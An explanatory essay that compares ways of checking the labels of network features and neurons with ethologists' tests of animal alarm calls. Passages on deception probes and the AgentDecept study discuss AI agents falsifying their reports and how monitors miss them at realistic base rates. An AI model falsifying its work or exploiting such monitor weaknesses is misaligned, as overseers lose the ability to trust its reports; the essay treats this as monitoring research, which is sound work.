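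To test whether features break down further, they trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of those features. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

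The test of completeness gives stronger evidence than the meta-SAE test. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is itself an SAE, trained to favour sparse answers. Even if the direction for Einstein can be written as a sum of directions for scientist, German and famous person, the network may not build it that way. Still, the results give no reason to treat any one dictionary size as the correct one, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

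Whether a network has a feature we can label "Einstein" depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When acoustics don't settle whether two calls are different types, researchers can test whether listeners respond to them differently. The equivalent test here would be whether later layers respond differently to the base64 letters feature and the base64 digits feature. If they don't, the split exists only in the dictionary.

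### Random directions and untrained networks

An SAE always returns a dictionary, just as a clustering program always returns clusters. A natural control is to score an SAE when part of it is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer, then ran this control.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a fixed set of 3,200. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions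 were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units, and whether it finds them can depend on its design.

They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions, because the true features of a real language model are unknown. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Each restricted version kept one of these halves at or near its random starting values. The scores below come from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The fact-editing test measures whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without disturbing others, such as the language Parisians speak.

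| Version | What stays random | Variance reconstructed | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, approximately | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions, exactly | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | What each feature responds to | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns of scores are for different SAE designs.)

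Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but the close matches in the table all come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each direction could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its start. In a model with 2,304 numbers per layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions do clearly worse on both measures in the table.

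Other tests separate them less well. In the usual check on labels, a language model is given only a feature's label and predicts which of 100 passages will activate the feature. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. In a test of how well a single feature picks out a concept such as positive sentiment, SAEs with a frozen decoder and fully trained SAEs both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck, which is a serious problem for the common practice of searching a dictionary for "the sentiment feature" and reporting the best match.

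These experiments always used a trained language model, and even a random direction in such a model's activations can pick up something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which marked words activated each feature.

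In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, so that the network received a different input for "earthquake" each time. Labels for those features were close to useless, which suggests that the other scores weren't high simply because the test was too easy.

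The likely explanation is that a network with random weights still turns the same word into the same starting numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "earthquake" in a network that has learned nothing about earthquakes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different words. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. The average label score did not reflect this difference. A label that names a word may therefore be accurate and still give no evidence that training produced the feature.

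A third control borrows a method from statistics for separating real associations from lucky ones. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to 512 of the most active features in an SAE for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Each feature got a fake twin, or *knockoff*, which correlated with the other features in the same way but had no connection of its own to the thing being predicted, the sentiment of film reviews. A classifier could use both the features and their knockoffs. The score for feature $j$ was

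$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gave the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gave the knockoff. A useless feature should lose to its knockoff about as often as it wins, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar set the cut-off for an expected false discovery rate of 10%, and 129 features passed. On average, then, up to 13 of those should be false.

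Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for commas would fail a test about sentiment but might still be a good feature. A real sentiment feature might also fail if another feature carried the same information. The knockoffs also assume that activations follow a bell curve, while SAE activations are usually zero, so the true error rate could be higher. The method is a useful correction for searching through hundreds of features at once, but it tests only whether a feature predicts $Y$, not whether the feature is one unit or several.

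### Back to single neurons

Neurons avoid part of this problem because they exist in the network before anyone trains an SAE. Researchers had moved away from them because so many seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding.

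In late 2026 several researchers argued that this had been too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two.

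Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately changes the claim a good deal. A neuron that is positive on text about ships and negative on text about tax mixes two unrelated topics, but it counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have two clean poles. Any number of those neurons could still respond to unrelated things on their two sides, so the share of whole neurons with a single function could in principle be anywhere from zero to 90%.

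There is a good reason to count a neuron's positive and negative poles as separate signals, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron affects the rest of the network by adding its activation times one fixed list of numbers, $w$. A positive activation adds some amount of $w$, and a negative one adds some amount of $-w$, which pushes the later layers in the opposite direction. So the receiver, here the later layers, gets a different signal from each sign. Counting poles also makes the comparison with SAEs fairer, because SAE features are never negative. If cats and car fronts were on the same pole, this reason for counting them separately would not apply, because the neuron would add the same $w$ for both.

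Cammarata notes that the 90% figure also depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", later responded to "diy" as well, and ended up responding to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats such cases as one job with offshoots. A stricter judge might count the last one as two or three jobs, much as one ethologist may count three call types where another counts a single graded call.

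In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. (That is a share of cases, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's share of poles.) One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron looks like a mix of unrelated concepts, but its one effect is to add "John", which it does only through negative activations. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Judging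 a neuron by its effect is like classifying calls by how listeners respond, and here it gives a different answer from judging by what activates the neuron, which is like clustering calls by sound.

Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and what later parts of the network do with its output. They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are polysemantic. Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. It is easy to tell a passage about the *Titanic*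 from a random one, so a better test of a description would be whether it can distinguish that passage from one about another shipwreck.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts, and the researchers made no cuts in a shared block that every token passes through. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that including this block raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. It also reports that, across 23 models, larger ones need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could explain a prediction by reading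 through that many neurons, even if every one had a clear label.

Neurons may also be the right units in only part of the network. Many SAEs, including those of Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues, work on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. If that is right, a researcher can start from the network's own units when studying neurons, but still has to choose and justify a dictionary when studying the residual stream.

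## Specificity: does the signal occur only with its supposed referent?

Once researchers have decided which sounds or activations count as one signal, they can test the production criterion, which requires that the referent reliably triggers the signal and that little else does. To do this, they measure how often the signal occurs without the referent and how often the referent occurs without the signal.

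A call can occur mostly in one context and still make up a minority of the calls given in that context. *Acoustic Structure and Contextual Use of Calls* (2016) sorts 8,120 calls of captive cheetahs by context. About 88% of the hisses came during offensive behaviour, so a hiss is a good sign of it. But only 23% of the calls during offensive behaviour were hisses, because the cheetahs growled much more often.

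*Precision* is the share of a signal's occurrences in which the referent is present, or p(referent given signal). *Sensitivity* is the share of the referent's occurrences that come with the signal, or p(signal given referent). In the invented example of the vervet that called at snakes, precision was 0.60 and sensitivity was 0.90.

Sensitivity is harder to measure in the field because researchers have to know when an animal could have called but didn't. Kuspiel, Bebbington and Kingma (2026), in *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies*, created such occasions by showing wild Dutch magpies a stuffed fox, polecat or sparrowhawk, or a harmless pigeon, for ten minutes. Lone magpies rarely gave alarms at any of the models. Pairs called much more, mainly at the foxes and polecats. So the sensitivity of a magpie's alarm depends on its company, and a collection of recorded alarms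 would leave out the magpies that saw a fox and didn't call.

### Vervet calls outside predator encounters

The vervet alarms had been famous for 35 years before anyone thoroughly measured how specific they were. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) analysed the tapes that Struhsaker made in 1963–64 and that Seyfarth and Cheney made between 1977 and 1988, along with new recordings from South Africa. According to Fischer's *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution* (2016), they did the study because vervets "chutter" at rival groups as well as at snakes. Earlier analyses had covered only some of the calls.

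Price and colleagues measured features of each call, such as its length, number of elements and pitch. They used discriminant function analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measurements that best separate known groups, to assign each call to a context. They classified each call using combinations calculated only from the other calls, so that its known context couldn't influence the result.

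The analysis put 98.7% of 235 calls in the right context when it included only the calls that females gave to eagles, snakes and ground predators (mostly leopards). When Price and colleagues added 269 calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

| Context of the female's call | Calls recorded | Share of these assigned correctly | Calls assigned to this context | Share of these that belonged there |
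|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground predator | 164 | 95% | 156 | 99% |
| Snake | 33 | 91% | 51 | 59% |
| Eagle | 38 | 82% | 80 | 39% |
| Fight between groups | 216 | 55% | 134 | 89% |
| Fight within a group | 53 | 47% | 83 | 30% |

Part of the fall has nothing to do with alarms, since 63 of the 144 errors were confusions between the two kinds of fight. Counting these as correct raises the score to 84%. The analysis also classified 62 fight calls as alarms, but only ten alarms as fight calls. So although a female who sees an eagle usually gives a call that sounds like an eagle alarm, such a call may well come from a fight. Of the 80 calls that the analysis classified as eagle alarms, females had given only 31 in response to eagles.

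Price and colleagues conclude that only the "chirps", the females' calls to leopards and other ground predators, clearly meet the production criterion. Even the chirps may not meet it, since Price and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of vervets chirping and barking when an eagle dived at them.

The evidence for specificity was weaker for the males' calls. The analysis matched 93.2% of East African males' alarms to the right predator, but there were too few recordings of these males barking in fights to compare their alarms with their fight barks. Price and colleagues therefore used 243 barks from 16 South African males, who had barked either at leopards (or model leopards) or during fights. The analysis classified 74.9% correctly, but 159 of the barks were to leopards, so answering "leopard" every time would have scored 65%. In a stricter test that allowed for differences between individual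 males, the result was only slightly better than chance and missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The use of model leopards doesn't seem to explain this, because barks at real leopards looked even more like fight barks, though there were too few of them for a statistical test.

The 98.7% and 71.4% figures for female vervet calls depend on which calls were compared, so neither is an overall measure of specificity. The higher figure covers only encounters with predators. The lower one comes from a deliberately hard comparison, because Price and colleagues chose fight calls that resembled alarms and left out the screams. The monkeys may also hear a difference that the measurements missed, although Price and colleagues think this unlikely. They write that measuring specificity strictly would require sampling all calls from all contexts, and that studies of only a few contexts probably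 overestimate it.

Other species show that a narrow sample can mislead. *Vocal communication in a complex multi-level society* (2013) reports that female Guinea baboons gave about 74% of their barks while foraging or travelling and 21% in alarm. Anyone who recorded these baboons only around predators would have called the bark an alarm call. A wider sample can also support a specific label. *Context-specific close-range “hoo” calls in wild gibbons (Hylobates lar)* (2015) compared the gibbons' soft "hoo" calls across foraging, meetings with neighbours, duets and encounters with predators, and found that the hoos given to birds of prey were clearly distinct from all the others.

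### Top passages are a narrow sample too

Labeling a network feature from the passages where it is most active is much like recording monkeys only near predators. Those passages are a small part of a single collection of text.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, across different collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were all questions about the meaning of a song, which suggests the label "song titles". But the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and mostly began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

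The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activators or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, against 14% of the random sets. Most of the patterns were therefore real, but they changed from one collection to the next. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Sets from randomly chosen directions had patterns about as often as those from neurons, at 82%.

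Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different region for each collection. Second, sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so almost any handful from the edge of a region will share a theme. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, and another found 0.56.

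This result is a reason to be cautious about the method, but it doesn't support a conclusion about neurons in general. The "neurons" were the individual numbers in the final layer's summary of a sentence, not the neurons inside layers that Cammarata and others defended in 2026. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four collections. They advised testing every label on several datasets, for the same reason that ethologists need to record calls in several contexts.

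Current tests of labels use passages from a feature's whole range of activation, along with harder comparisons. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) gave a language model up to ten of the passages that activated a feature most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its activation range, and asked for a one-sentence label. A second language model saw only the label and had to tell passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. The inactive passages were random in the easy version of the test, while those in the hard version activated a different feature with a similar direction. These *hard negatives* serve the same purpose as the alarm-like calls from vervet fights.

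The score is the chance that the second model rates an active passage above an inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. For randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs, labels written by the model Qwen averaged 0.79 on the easy version and 0.68 on the hard one across eight language models. Labels by another model, Mistral, averaged 0.76 and 0.68. So a fair part of a label's apparent success comes from how easy it is to tell its topic from random text.

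Delisle and Tan found a worse problem among the features whose removal did the most damage. Qwen's labels for the top 100 of these features in GPT-2 scored 0.47 even on the easy version, no better than guessing, while Mistral's scored 0.67. Many of these features turned out to be artefacts, so a large effect on the network did not guarantee that a feature had a describable topic. A few enormous activations dominate GPT-2's middle layer, and each training run of the SAE rebuilds them from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction these activations share before training the SAE, the labels for the top features rose to about 0.72 with either model.

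Researchers can also build hard cases by hand, as *Position* did to stress-test deception probes. Besides sarcasm and recitation, its tests included honest texts in which a model played a game of giving only wrong answers, spoke as a medieval peasant who has the facts wrong, or translated somebody else's lie. The probes often had high false-alarm rates, which a test set that pairs lies with plain factual statements would not have revealed.

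### When the topic is present and the feature is silent

Hard negatives can show that a label is too broad, because such a label also fits passages on which the feature is inactive. But Delisle and Tan picked those passages because a similar feature was active on them, so the scores don't show how often a feature misses its own topic. Researchers can measure both errors directly on artificial data, where they know which true features are present in each example, but not in a real language model, where the true features are unknown. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data to give each SAE feature a precision and a sensitivity for the true feature it matches best.

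In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) worked around this without using labels. For each SAE feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They showed these to a language model and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it. For example, a feature whose passages are all about watermelons should activate on most new sentences about watermelons.

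They applied the test to a large SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the usual interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature is active instead of a broader one in some cases where the broader one should be.

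Most of the new texts that failed to activate their feature did not fail because they were poor imitations. Human judges compared 102 texts with a feature's original passages, without knowing where each text came from. The sample included 62 new texts, all of which had failed to activate their feature. The judges called 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals and only one unrelated. They called 83% of the passages that had activated the feature indistinguishable, but there were only 24 such passages, so the gap between 79% and 83% means little.

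The 6% figure applies only to the 2,061 features that Tian and colleagues kept from an initial 10,000. They dropped features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or that often stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own passages. This filter makes the test fairer, since a feature that needs a long context would fail it for lack of context. But it also removes nearly four-fifths of the dictionary, including most of the rare and context-dependent features, and nobody knows how those would have scored.

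The test can also miss labels that are too broad. If a feature's passages all concern earthquakes in Japan, the new texts will too, and the feature can get a perfect score even if it never activates on texts about earthquakes in Chile. The label "earthquakes" would then be too broad. Some automatic labels do seem to have this problem, since adding an automatic label to the instructions in early trials made the new texts *less* likely to activate the feature.

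Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85–0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000. At a given size, SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity. Both results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that dictionary size hardly mattered and that allowing more active features made rare features less dependable. The two teams used different language models and tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

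### How common is the referent?

Even a feature that does well on both questions can be wrong most of the time it is active. Suppose a feature is active on 95% of deceptive passages and on 1% of all others. A researcher tests it on equal numbers of each, and then somebody uses it to monitor ordinary text, where one passage in 1,000 is deceptive. For 100,000 passages, the numbers are:

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
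|---|---|---|
| Deceptive passages | 50,000 | 100 |
| Deceptive passages that activate the feature | 47,500 | 95 |
| Other passages | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Other passages that activate the feature | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The feature itself is the same in both columns. In general, if $h$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of other passages that activate the feature) and $\pi$ is the *base rate*, the share of all passages that are deceptive, then

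$\text{precision} = \dfrac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$

When deception is this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the feature's activations to be correct.

Scores that measure only how well a detector ranks cases don't change with the base rate, so they can't reveal this problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraudulent callers, shows precision varying more than tenfold between settings while the ranking score stays the same. It recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only when fraud is more likely, such as before a large money transfer, because the base rate is higher then.

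*AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to detect falsification by AI agents, using the activations of a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts of the agents at work. The main probe had a ranking score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered it, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If one transcript in 1,000 contained falsification and 2% of the honest ones triggered the probe, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. The actual share would probably be even lower, because a transcript has many turns and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

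The vervet results also depend on base rates. About 82% of the females' calls to eagles sounded like eagle alarms, but so did about 18% of their fight calls. If vervets gave these fight calls as often as eagle alarms, about 82% of the calls that sounded like eagle alarms would be actual eagle alarms. If they gave ten fight calls for every eagle alarm, only 31% would be. The tapes don't show which ratio is closer to the truth, because they contain only the calls the researchers happened to collect.

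This shows that the production criterion is ambiguous. "Little else produces the signal" could mean that the signal is rare when the referent is absent. The deception feature passes on that reading, since it is active on only 1% of other passages. The phrase could also mean that few occurrences of the signal have another cause. The feature fails badly on this second reading, because over 90% of its activations have another cause. Anyone who claims that a feature is "specific to deception" needs to say which meaning they intend and what mixture of text the claim applies to.

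### When false alarms are worth having

A defender of the label "deception" can reply that low precision may be good design. A smoke detector is still a fire alarm even though burnt toast sets it off far more often than house fires do. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this to the body's defences, such as pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety. When responding does far less harm than missing a real danger, and the evidence is uncertain, the best possible system will produce many false alarms.

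The arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real given the signal, $F$ the cost of responding for nothing, and $M$ the extra cost of failing to respond to a real danger. Responding is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$p > \dfrac{F}{F+M}$

If failing to run from a leopard is 100 times as bad for a monkey as running for nothing, the monkey should run whenever the chance of a leopard is above about 1%, so a signal with a precision of 9% is well worth heeding. In the deception example, if each missed deception were 100 times as bad as a needless check, ignoring all the feature's activations would be as bad as 9,500 needless checks, while checking every activation would lead to 999.

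The same trade-off applies to the caller. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) models an animal that has uncertain evidence of a predator and must either flee and call or stay and keep feeding. The payoff of each choice depends on whether the predator is there, and these payoffs determine how much evidence the animal should need before it calls. An animal that gives alarm calls at pigeons may therefore know what it is looking for and have a sensibly low threshold for calling.

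Some evidence suggests that listeners care more about misses than about false alarms. Meise, Franks and Bro-Jørgensen (2018), in *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, studied 12 herbivores of the Kenyan savannah, including zebras, impalas and giraffes, which listen to each other's alarms. They showed the animals life-sized photographs of five predators to see which species call at which. From this they calculated how consistently each species calls at the listener's own predators, and how reliably its calls indicate those predators and not others. In 2,433 playbacks, listeners raised their heads more often for callers that rarely missed a predator. Whether the caller also gave alarms that were irrelevant to the listener had no detectable effect.

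This is fairly weak support for the smoke-detector argument. The effect of consistency appeared in only one of six measures of response, at the 5% level, which could be chance. Failing to detect an effect of false alarms also doesn't show that there was none. Meise and colleagues suggest another explanation, that listeners may learn what a call means more easily if they hear it nearly every time a predator appears.

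For network features, the argument depends on what determines how much misses and false alarms matter. Training a language model penalises bad predictions, so a neuron that is active too often could be useful if its misses harm the predictions more than its false alarms do, and if later layers can easily cancel the false alarms. An SAE's training doesn't account for how a miss or a false alarm would affect the network later on, so the argument is weaker for a low-precision SAE feature. A person who sets the threshold on a deception monitor can openly choose how much weight to give each kind of error.

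The smoke-detector defence also needs independent evidence of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any error rate for any label. "Fire" is a reasonable label for what a smoke detector detects because people know why they installed it and what a missed fire would do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a feature found in a dictionary of a million features. Retraining a small network with a heavier penalty for missing the supposed referent could provide some evidence. If the smoke-detector account is right, the feature should become active on more borderline cases, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

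## Response: what the signal does when its referent is absent

Error rates describe what triggers a signal, but not how it affects the receiver. A signal can have a specific trigger without having a specific effect. Some species give different alarm calls in different circumstances, yet react the same way to whichever call a researcher plays. Similarly, a network feature could be active on every earthquake report and on nothing else, yet have no effect on the later layers.

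The perception criterion covers this second half. No number of records of natural events can establish that a signal meets it, because a real alarm usually comes with other cues. An observer can estimate p(run | alarm), the chance that a monkey runs given that it has heard an alarm. The criterion concerns p(run | do(alarm)), the chance that it runs when a researcher brings the alarm about. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

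*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies the same distinction to networks, with refusal as its example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher can also say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it has identified *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new kinds of attack. A label that predicts when a feature will be active on new text is only evidence of the first kind, that something can be decoded from the activations.

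### Building a playback

The ornithologist Kroodsma, in *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986), invented a flawed experiment to criticise it. Male blue-winged warblers have two types of song, and the imaginary study tests whether they can tell local versions from foreign ones. The researcher records one example of each type in Amherst, Massachusetts, and one of each in Millbrook, New York, and plays them to ten Amherst males. The males respond differently to the local and foreign versions of one song type after 20 playbacks (P = 0.05), but not to those of the other type after another 20 (P = 0.50). The researcher concludes that warblers recognise dialects in one type of song but not in the other.

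The whole study rests on four recordings. If one of the Millbrook songs was muffled or unusually long, the males may have reacted to that, and repeating the playbacks would not reveal this. Ten birds that each hear the songs twice are still a sample of ten, not 20. Both mistakes are forms of *pseudoreplication*, the use of statistical tests on treatments that were not replicated or on replicates that were not independent (Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues, 2001, *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later*).

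Some arithmetic shows how little the extra trials help. Suppose that responses to a call type vary between recordings with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and between trials with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If a researcher shares $m$ recordings evenly among $n$ trials, each on a different animal, the variance of the average response is

$\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{n}$

With $\sigma_r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_t^2 = 4$, 20 trials of a single recording give a variance of 1.2. Increasing to 200 trials of that recording lowers the variance only to 1.02, whereas using a different recording in each of the 20 trials lowers it to 0.25. Kroodsma recommended a new recording for every playback, or at least four or five for 20 playbacks.

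Field researchers now try to ensure that their results don't depend on particular recordings. *Differential weighting of lion vocalizations and oxpecker alarm calls in giraffes* (2026) used 28 sets of sounds, each with one sequence of lion calls, one of oxpecker calls and one of dove calls, drawn at random from larger pools. The team tested 35 giraffes, played each set to at most two of them, and included the identity of the recordings in the statistical analysis.

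Researchers also need to choose playback volume carefully, because loudness can be part of the signal. Wilson and Evans (2012), in *Fowl communicate the size, speed and proximity of avian stimuli*, recorded 24 male chickens as they watched wild birds through a window. A male's quietest alarm averaged 60 decibels and his loudest 78, and birds that looked closer, larger and faster drew louder calls. When Wilson and Evans played the alarms to hens, the louder ones produced stronger initial responses and delayed the end of feeding. A researcher who turns up the volume to ensure a reaction may therefore change the message, or merely startle the bird.

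Fischer and colleagues also advise hiding the loudspeaker in the direction where the recorded animal might plausibly be, up a tree if necessary, while the real animal is out of the listener's sight. They recommend occasional mock trials, with everything set up but no sound played, so that the animals don't learn to associate the equipment with the call. The person who scores the video should work with the sound off and without knowing which call was played, and a second person should score about a fifth of the clips as a check.

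The remaining choice is which response to score. Turning toward the loudspeaker is easy to see on film, but it shows only that the animal noticed the sound. Fischer and colleagues point out that animals look longer at things that are important and also at things that are new, so a long look at the speaker is ambiguous. Ducheminsky also recorded how 136 South African vervets responded to natural alarms, and their most common first reaction was the same as in the playbacks, a look toward the source of the sound. The calls clearly got the monkeys' attention, but looking at the caller is no better suited to eagles than to jackals, so it can't show what the monkeys took the call to be about.

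### Two chicken studies

*On the meaning of alarm calls* describes an experiment with most of these precautions. In the laboratory, the researchers used a video monitor to show male chickens a computer animation of a soaring bird of prey, which prompted aerial alarms, and a 60-second film of a raccoon, which prompted ground alarms. The researchers then chose six recordings of each type of call, to cover the natural range of pitch and duration, and played them to hens, with background noise as a control. An observer who didn't know which sound a hen had heard scored the videos of the hens frame by frame.

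Using six varied recordings was sensible. *Variation in the structure of a referential signal* reports that ground alarms come in several distinct sub-types and that a calling male switches abruptly between them, so a single recording might have represented only one sub-type.

Food calls were a harder case because they could plausibly be explained without reference to food. A male that finds something edible is more likely to call if a hen is present. Hens might come to him because they expect to eat, or because a male who makes that sound is unlikely to attack them. Evans and Evans (1999), in *Chicken food calls are functionally referential*, ran two playback experiments with isolated hens, comparing food calls with ground alarms, which are acoustically similar, and contact calls, which occur in similar social circumstances.

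| Study | Sounds | Responses that differed between sounds | Responses that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the meaning of alarm calls* | Aerial alarms, ground alarms, background noise | Aerial: running toward cover, crouching, looking up. Ground: standing tall | Scanning from side to side, which increased after both alarms |
| Evans and Evans | Food calls, ground alarms, contact calls | Food: looking down, and fixing on the ground with both eyes, as hens do before they peck | Approaching, contact calling, turning to the loudspeaker, moving about more |

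In the alarm study, each alarm was the best control for the other, because general fright could explain why hens crouched at one sound but not why they stood tall at the other. The background noise was a weaker control, since almost any call would differ from it.

Hens made a small downward movement of the head only after food calls, which suggests that the calls mean food. They also came closer after food calls, but they did the same after the other sounds, so coming closer was not evidence of that meaning. If the researchers had played only food calls, they would probably have thought it was.

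Neither control was perfect by itself. Ground alarms sound like food calls, but they might have made the hens too wary to look for food. Contact calls wouldn't have made them wary, but they sound different from food calls. Since the hens didn't look down in response to either control, the general sound of food calls and the company of a peaceful male are both unlikely to explain why they looked down when they heard food calls. This kind of playback can't show whether the hens expected food or simply looked down by reflex.

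### Playing a feature to a network

Steering is a network's version of a playback, and most of the field precautions have a counterpart:

| In the field | In a network |
|---|---|
| Several recordings of each call type | Many unrelated texts, and versions of the feature from separately trained dictionaries |
| Background noise | A random direction of the same length |
| A call with a similar sound | A feature with a similar direction but a different label |
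| A call from similar occasions | A feature that is active on similar texts |
| Natural loudness | A strength that the feature reaches on ordinary text |
| A plausible position for the loudspeaker | Steering at tokens where the feature could be active |
| A mock trial | The full procedure with a strength of zero |
| A scorer who can't hear the call | A judge who doesn't know which feature the researcher steered |

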